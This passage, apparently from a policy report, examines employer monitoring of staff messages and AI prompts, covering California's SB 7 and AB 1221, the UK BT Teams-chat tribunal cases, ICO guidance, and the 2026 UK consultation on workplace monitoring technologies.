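| AB 1221, California, 2025 | Required 30 days' notice of new surveillance tools; barred using them to infer health, religion or emotional state | Not law by the end of 2025 |
| AB 1331, California, 2025 | Barred surveillance in places such as break rooms, and off duty | Not law by the end of 2025 |

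In July 2026, state legislatures were still "scrambling" to respond to AI monitoring, according to *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses’ Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026).

The two California bills that got the most attention were SB 7 and AB 1221. SB 7, which covered decisions, would have stopped the clerk's employer from dismissing her on a prompt score alone. It would also have stopped the employer from using software to predict which staff would exercise their legal rights, which arguably includes making a formal complaint. AB 1221 covered the monitoring itself, so its ban on inferring health would have applied to a program that labelled her question about the numb hand, even if nobody acted on the label.

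Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that SB 7 was too broad. They said its definition of an automated system could cover everyday software for scheduling or sorting applications, and that small firms would have to write notices about harmless tools. Governor Gavin Newsom largely agreed. In his veto message, he criticised unfocused notification requirements that applied even to innocuous tools, and said the state should first see how well its new privacy regulations worked.

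The objection about breadth is fair for the notice rules, because workers who receive a notice for every piece of software will stop reading them, as New York's handbook sentence suggests. It is weaker for the dismissal rule, because a scheduling program doesn't fire anyone. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 7, presented the bill as a requirement for human oversight, not a ban on the technology. Lawmakers could have kept the dismissal rule and cut the notices.

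Waiting for the privacy regulations also has a drawback, because they cover only software that replaces human judgment. An employer can avoid their notice and opt-out duties by having a manager genuinely review each recommendation. Employers could easily have satisfied SB 7 in a similar way, since it too banned relying on software alone. Neither would do much about a manager who reads the clerk's prompts himself.

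Security is a better reason to be careful with AB 1221. A company that finds staff pasting customer records into a new chatbot may need to start monitoring that day, and the 30 days' notice would let the leak continue for a month. Supporters can answer that the company could block the chatbot immediately, and that lawmakers could allow later notice in emergencies, as Norway does for employee mailboxes.

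Employers also argue that complying with different state laws is expensive, which is true for a company with staff in 30 states. A single federal law would address that complaint. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would have been such a law, though it would have imposed more duties than most states do.

MCI would have fallen largely outside SB 7, because Meta said it was collecting training data and not making decisions about staff. AB 1221's notice period would have given employees a month to object before the recording began, but no way to refuse it, such as the opt-out that Meta now says it would offer if the program returned.

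## United Kingdom: the BT messages case and the 2026 consultation

American employers can usually dismiss workers without giving a reason, but in Britain an employee with two years' service can ask an employment tribunal to decide whether a dismissal was fair. Tribunals have recently decided such claims from several people whom BT dismissed over Microsoft Teams messages. The messages were not AI prompts, but Microsoft's legal-search tool finds Teams chats and Copilot prompts in the same mailboxes, so an employer could search prompts the same way.

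### The search in Dundee

In January 2025 BT received a report that staff were misusing its messaging systems at a contact centre in Dundee, Scotland. Its investigators searched Teams messages from 1 October 2024 to 9 January 2025 for worrying language. BT then dismissed 12 people, according to *Mr J Caird v British Telecommunications Plc*, an Employment Tribunal judgment on one of the dismissals.

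Kasam Khokhar and Lynsey Miller were apparently two of the others. According to PJH Law's *In Khokhar & Miller v British Telecommunications Plc*, a colleague had used a team chat to express anger at someone, in words that implied violence if taken literally, and Khokhar and Miller had replied in support. BT said their messages "could be deemed as inciting violence", as HR Grapevine's *BT duo accused of 'inciting violence' against colleague in Teams chat* (2026) reports, and dismissed them for gross misconduct. They both won in the Employment Tribunal's *Mr K Khokhar and Ms L Miller v British Telecommunications plc* (2026) and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553.

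The tribunal criticised how BT reached its decisions. Illingworth reports that the judge found the managers "had approached matters with a completely closed mind". PJH Law says BT should have investigated more widely and considered a lesser penalty. According to Excello Law's *When is an employer justified in dismissing an employee?*, BT also ignored the context and the workplace culture. Vioque (2026), in *BT To Pay £58K To Staff Members Fired Over Chat Remarks*, adds that BT had not trained staff to use the platform properly. None of these accounts mentions criticism of BT for reading the messages.

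### What the search missed

The judgment on Jack Caird, a customer service adviser, describes three of his conversations that the search had found. In one, he called a colleague an "Arab bastard". In another, he complained that Islamophobia Awareness Month lasted "a full month" and added, "cos thats what this nation needs right now". A colleague then joked about bombing it. In the third, he mentioned a planned visit to Auschwitz, and a colleague joked about the victims' shoes.

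Caird explained that the insult was about football: supporters of Dundee United are known as "the Arabs", and he follows their rivals, Dundee. The manager who heard the case knew the nickname and dropped that charge, but dismissed him anyway, partly because Caird had not challenged his colleagues' jokes. BT had never charged him with that, and its policies did not say that staying silent could be misconduct. At the appeal, a second manager interviewed the colleague Caird had insulted, who confirmed that he supported Dundee United. The manager then ruled that the insult was a serious breach after all.

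The tribunal found the dismissal unfair and awarded Caird £10,926. It noted that the investigators had searched only for language and had interviewed nobody. The first manager to speak to Caird recommended a charge of gross misconduct after a 15-minute meeting in which he asked Caird no questions. Both later managers overlooked the words "a full month", which supported Caird's explanation that he was objecting to the length of the event.

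This does not mean the search was lawful. In an unfair dismissal case, a tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds after a reasonable investigation, and chose a penalty that a reasonable employer might choose. Caird represented himself, and the list of issues he agreed with BT did not include whether the company should have read his messages. Other tribunals can decide differently.

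Employers can win such cases too. Fujitsu dismissed a man for what its decision-maker called "deliberate repeated hateful verbal abuse" of colleagues in an online chat, and a tribunal rejected his unfair dismissal claim, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Employee with ADHD dismissed for sending offensive messages*. But he won three claims that Fujitsu had failed to make adjustments for his disability.

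### Running the same search on prompts

An employer that kept a year of prompts could search all of them after a single report. Suppose the payroll clerk, furious with her manager, once asked an assistant for the rudest resignation letter it could write, then deleted it. A search for abusive language would find the request, and unlike Caird, she would have no colleague to confirm that it was a joke. Her next message might show that she never meant to send the letter, but an investigator who read only the search results would miss it.

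A prompt, however, has no audience. BT's manager asked Caird how a Muslim colleague would have felt on reading the exchange, but nobody at the clerk's company would have read her letter if the employer had not searched for it. A charge of harassment or incitement against her would therefore be hard to sustain. An employer is more likely to use a prompt as evidence of a plan, such as copying the customer list before leaving, and the clerk would then need a chance to explain what she meant.

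These rulings give employers more reason to write clear rules than to stop searching staff messages. BT had encouraged staff to use Teams since the pandemic and had never told them to keep non-work chat off it. PJH Law advises employers to update their policies and train staff. An employer that told staff in writing to use its AI assistant only for work would be in a stronger position than BT, even if it searched more.

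An assistant also played a small part in Caird's case. The second manager recorded the appeal hearing, and Copilot summarised the transcript in notes. The tribunal received the notes but not the transcript. A worker who has to explain a prompt at a hearing would be wise to ask for the transcript too, in case the summary leaves out something in her favour.

### Private messages on a work computer

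In the Employment Tribunal case *Ms K L Coleman v Thermoelectric Conversion Systems Ltd* (2026), part of the complaint was about the reading of messages itself. Coleman was a finance administrator at a research company with about 10 staff. The company had asked employees to put their personal WhatsApp accounts on their work computers. In 2025 the managing director reset her password to look for a spreadsheet. WhatsApp opened on her private chat with a colleague, and the director read about 30 pages of it.

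The company suspended her, citing her language, her comments about colleagues and her remarks about how to get the most out of her holiday entitlement. She resigned and won a claim of *constructive dismissal*, meaning that the employer's conduct was so bad that she was entitled to treat it as a dismissal. Her compensation was about £8,000. She won even though the company's policy stated that it owned all data on its systems.

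Coleman relied on four acts: the reading of the messages, their use against her, an unjustified disciplinary case and the company's refusal to let her representative speak for her. It is therefore hard to tell whether the reading alone would have been enough. Excello Law says the company overstepped reasonable boundaries in how it investigated and escalated private messages. The clerk would have a similar argument if a manager looking for the overtime sheet found her personal ChatGPT account open on her office computer and kept reading.

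### What the regulator asks of employers

Whether an employer may search messages or prompts at all depends mainly on data protection law. The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. In its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the ICO asks employers to have a clear purpose and a legal ground, tell workers what they monitor and why, and choose the least intrusive method that works.

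An employer must write a *data protection impact assessment* before starting monitoring that is intrusive or likely to carry high risk. The assessment describes the monitoring, tests whether it is necessary and sets out how to reduce the risks. The UK government lists profiling and continuous monitoring as examples that require one, so an employer would need an assessment before switching on a risk score that counts workers' prompts. The government also says employers should avoid capturing details of private or family life when they monitor remote workers or personal devices, which is difficult if the tool records everything someone types into a chatbot.

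Under these rules, the weak point in BT's search is its breadth. One report of misuse justifies looking at the people and chats it names, but it less clearly justifies searching more than three months of messages for any worrying language. BT could argue that the first results gave it reason to look further.

The ICO has since updated its guidance on decisions that software makes alone, because Parliament changed the law. Under the EU GDPR, an employer may let software alone make a decision that seriously affects someone only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets British employers rely on almost any of the usual legal grounds for such decisions, including legitimate interests. They must tell the person about the decision, let the person comment on it and contest it, and provide human review on request.

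A British employer could therefore let a program reject the clerk for promotion because of her prompt score, provided the employer had a legal ground and offered those safeguards. But the act still sets much stricter conditions for decisions based even partly on health data or other specially protected information. If the program had processed her question about the numb hand, the employer would probably need her explicit consent. Workplace logs mix such questions with spreadsheet queries, so the stricter conditions would probably apply to many prompt scores.

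Under the act, a decision is automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. According to the government's consultation paper, a risk score meant to support managers can become an automated decision if their oversight is only token. A manager who treated a list of flagged prompts the way BT's managers treated their search results would come close to making an automated decision.

### What the government proposed

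The consultation on "workplace monitoring technologies" ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and covered England, Wales and Scotland. It defines these technologies as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyse information about workers and their activities, or to make decisions based on it. The tools don't have to use AI, so one that only counts log-ins qualifies.

The definition does not mention AI assistants. Purview and network gateways that capture prompts clearly fit it, because they are designed to collect information about workers. Copilot is a less clear case, since an employer buys it for tasks such as drafting letters and the logging is included. A German works council would only need to show that Copilot could monitor staff, whereas the British definition depends on what the employer uses the tool for. An employer that had never opened its Copilot logs might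 argue that it was not monitoring anyone. When the paper asks which kinds of monitoring people experience, the options include keystroke logging, webcams and automated scoring but not stored chats, so a worker whose employer only keeps her prompts would have to choose "other".

The paper sets out eight principles for good practice, which the government wants to apply whichever policy it chooses. The right-hand column of the table applies them to prompts.

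| Principle | What employers should do | For stored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and rationale | Name the problem that the tool addresses | "Stopping leaks of pay data", not "business purposes" |
| Transparency and understanding | Explain in plain language what they collect and how it affects decisions | Tell staff who can read prompts, and when |
| Worker engagement and voice | Involve workers or their representatives | Show them the keyword lists |
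| Fairness and equality | Check whether scores put some groups at a disadvantage | Test whether a clarity score marks down people writing in a second language |
| Necessity, proportionality and privacy | Prefer less intrusive methods and resist widening the use | Study adoption with group totals; keep security logs out of appraisals |
| Human oversight and accountability | Have a manager consider the context, and let workers challenge decisions | Ask the worker what a flagged prompt meant |
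| Dignity and wellbeing | Look for effects on mental health | Ask whether staff now avoid the assistant |
| Accuracy, reliability and review | Check regularly that the tool works and is still needed | Count how many flags turned out to be mistakes |

BT would have done better under the sixth principle, since its managers had the context in front of them and did not use it.

### A code, a duty or guidance

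The government offered three options. The weakest is guidance without legal force, which it could update quickly but which employers could ignore.

The second is a *statutory code of practice*, which Parliament would approve. Breaking it would not be an offence or give anyone a right to sue. But if a worker won an unfair dismissal or discrimination claim and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could raise the compensation by up to 25%.

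In Caird's case, the tribunal added 10%, or £814, because BT had carelessly broken an existing code on disciplinary procedure. The full 25% would have been about £2,035, which is unlikely to change how a company the size of BT behaves. The code would also not help the clerk if her manager read her prompts and held them against her without dismissing or discriminating against her, because she would have no claim for the tribunal to increase. Many people who are not legally employees can't claim unfair dismissal at all.

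The third option is a new law requiring employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before they introduce monitoring. Employers would have to aim for agreement but, unlike in Germany, could go ahead without it. If an employer skipped the process, workers could go to a tribunal, but it might award a payment rather than order the employer to switch off the tool.

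Unions have wanted something like this for years. The Trades Union Congress, the federation to which most British unions belong, published a draft bill in 2024 that would have made employers consult unions before using high-risk AI at work. The governing party's programme, the Plan to Make Work Pay, says that surveillance technology should be subject to consultation and negotiation, and only the third option would make that compulsory. The paper also lists objections to that option. Small firms may have no personnel staff to run a negotiation, and a long process could put employers off useful technology.

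The government said in July that it had no settled preference and might not intervene if the evidence showed no clear problem. It promised to publish a response.

A duty to consult would also have to specify when it applies. The closest British model, consultation over mass redundancies, deals with a single event, but monitoring is often introduced through pilots and software updates. In May 2026, Microsoft gave risk analysts access to AI conversations by default. Under such a duty, an employer that had already consulted its staff about the tool might have had to consult them again about a change it had not chosen.
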